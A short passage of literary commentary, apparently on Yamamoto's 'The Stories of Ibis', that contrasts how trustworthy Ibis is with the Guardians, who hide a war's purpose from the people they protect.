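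Yamamoto made the Guardians harder to trust than Ibis. Ibis explains her people's history to the storyteller, but the Guardians are part of a war whose purpose is hidden from the people they protect. Ibis can also wait for the storyteller to make up his mind, while people may die each day the Guardians spend on persuasion.
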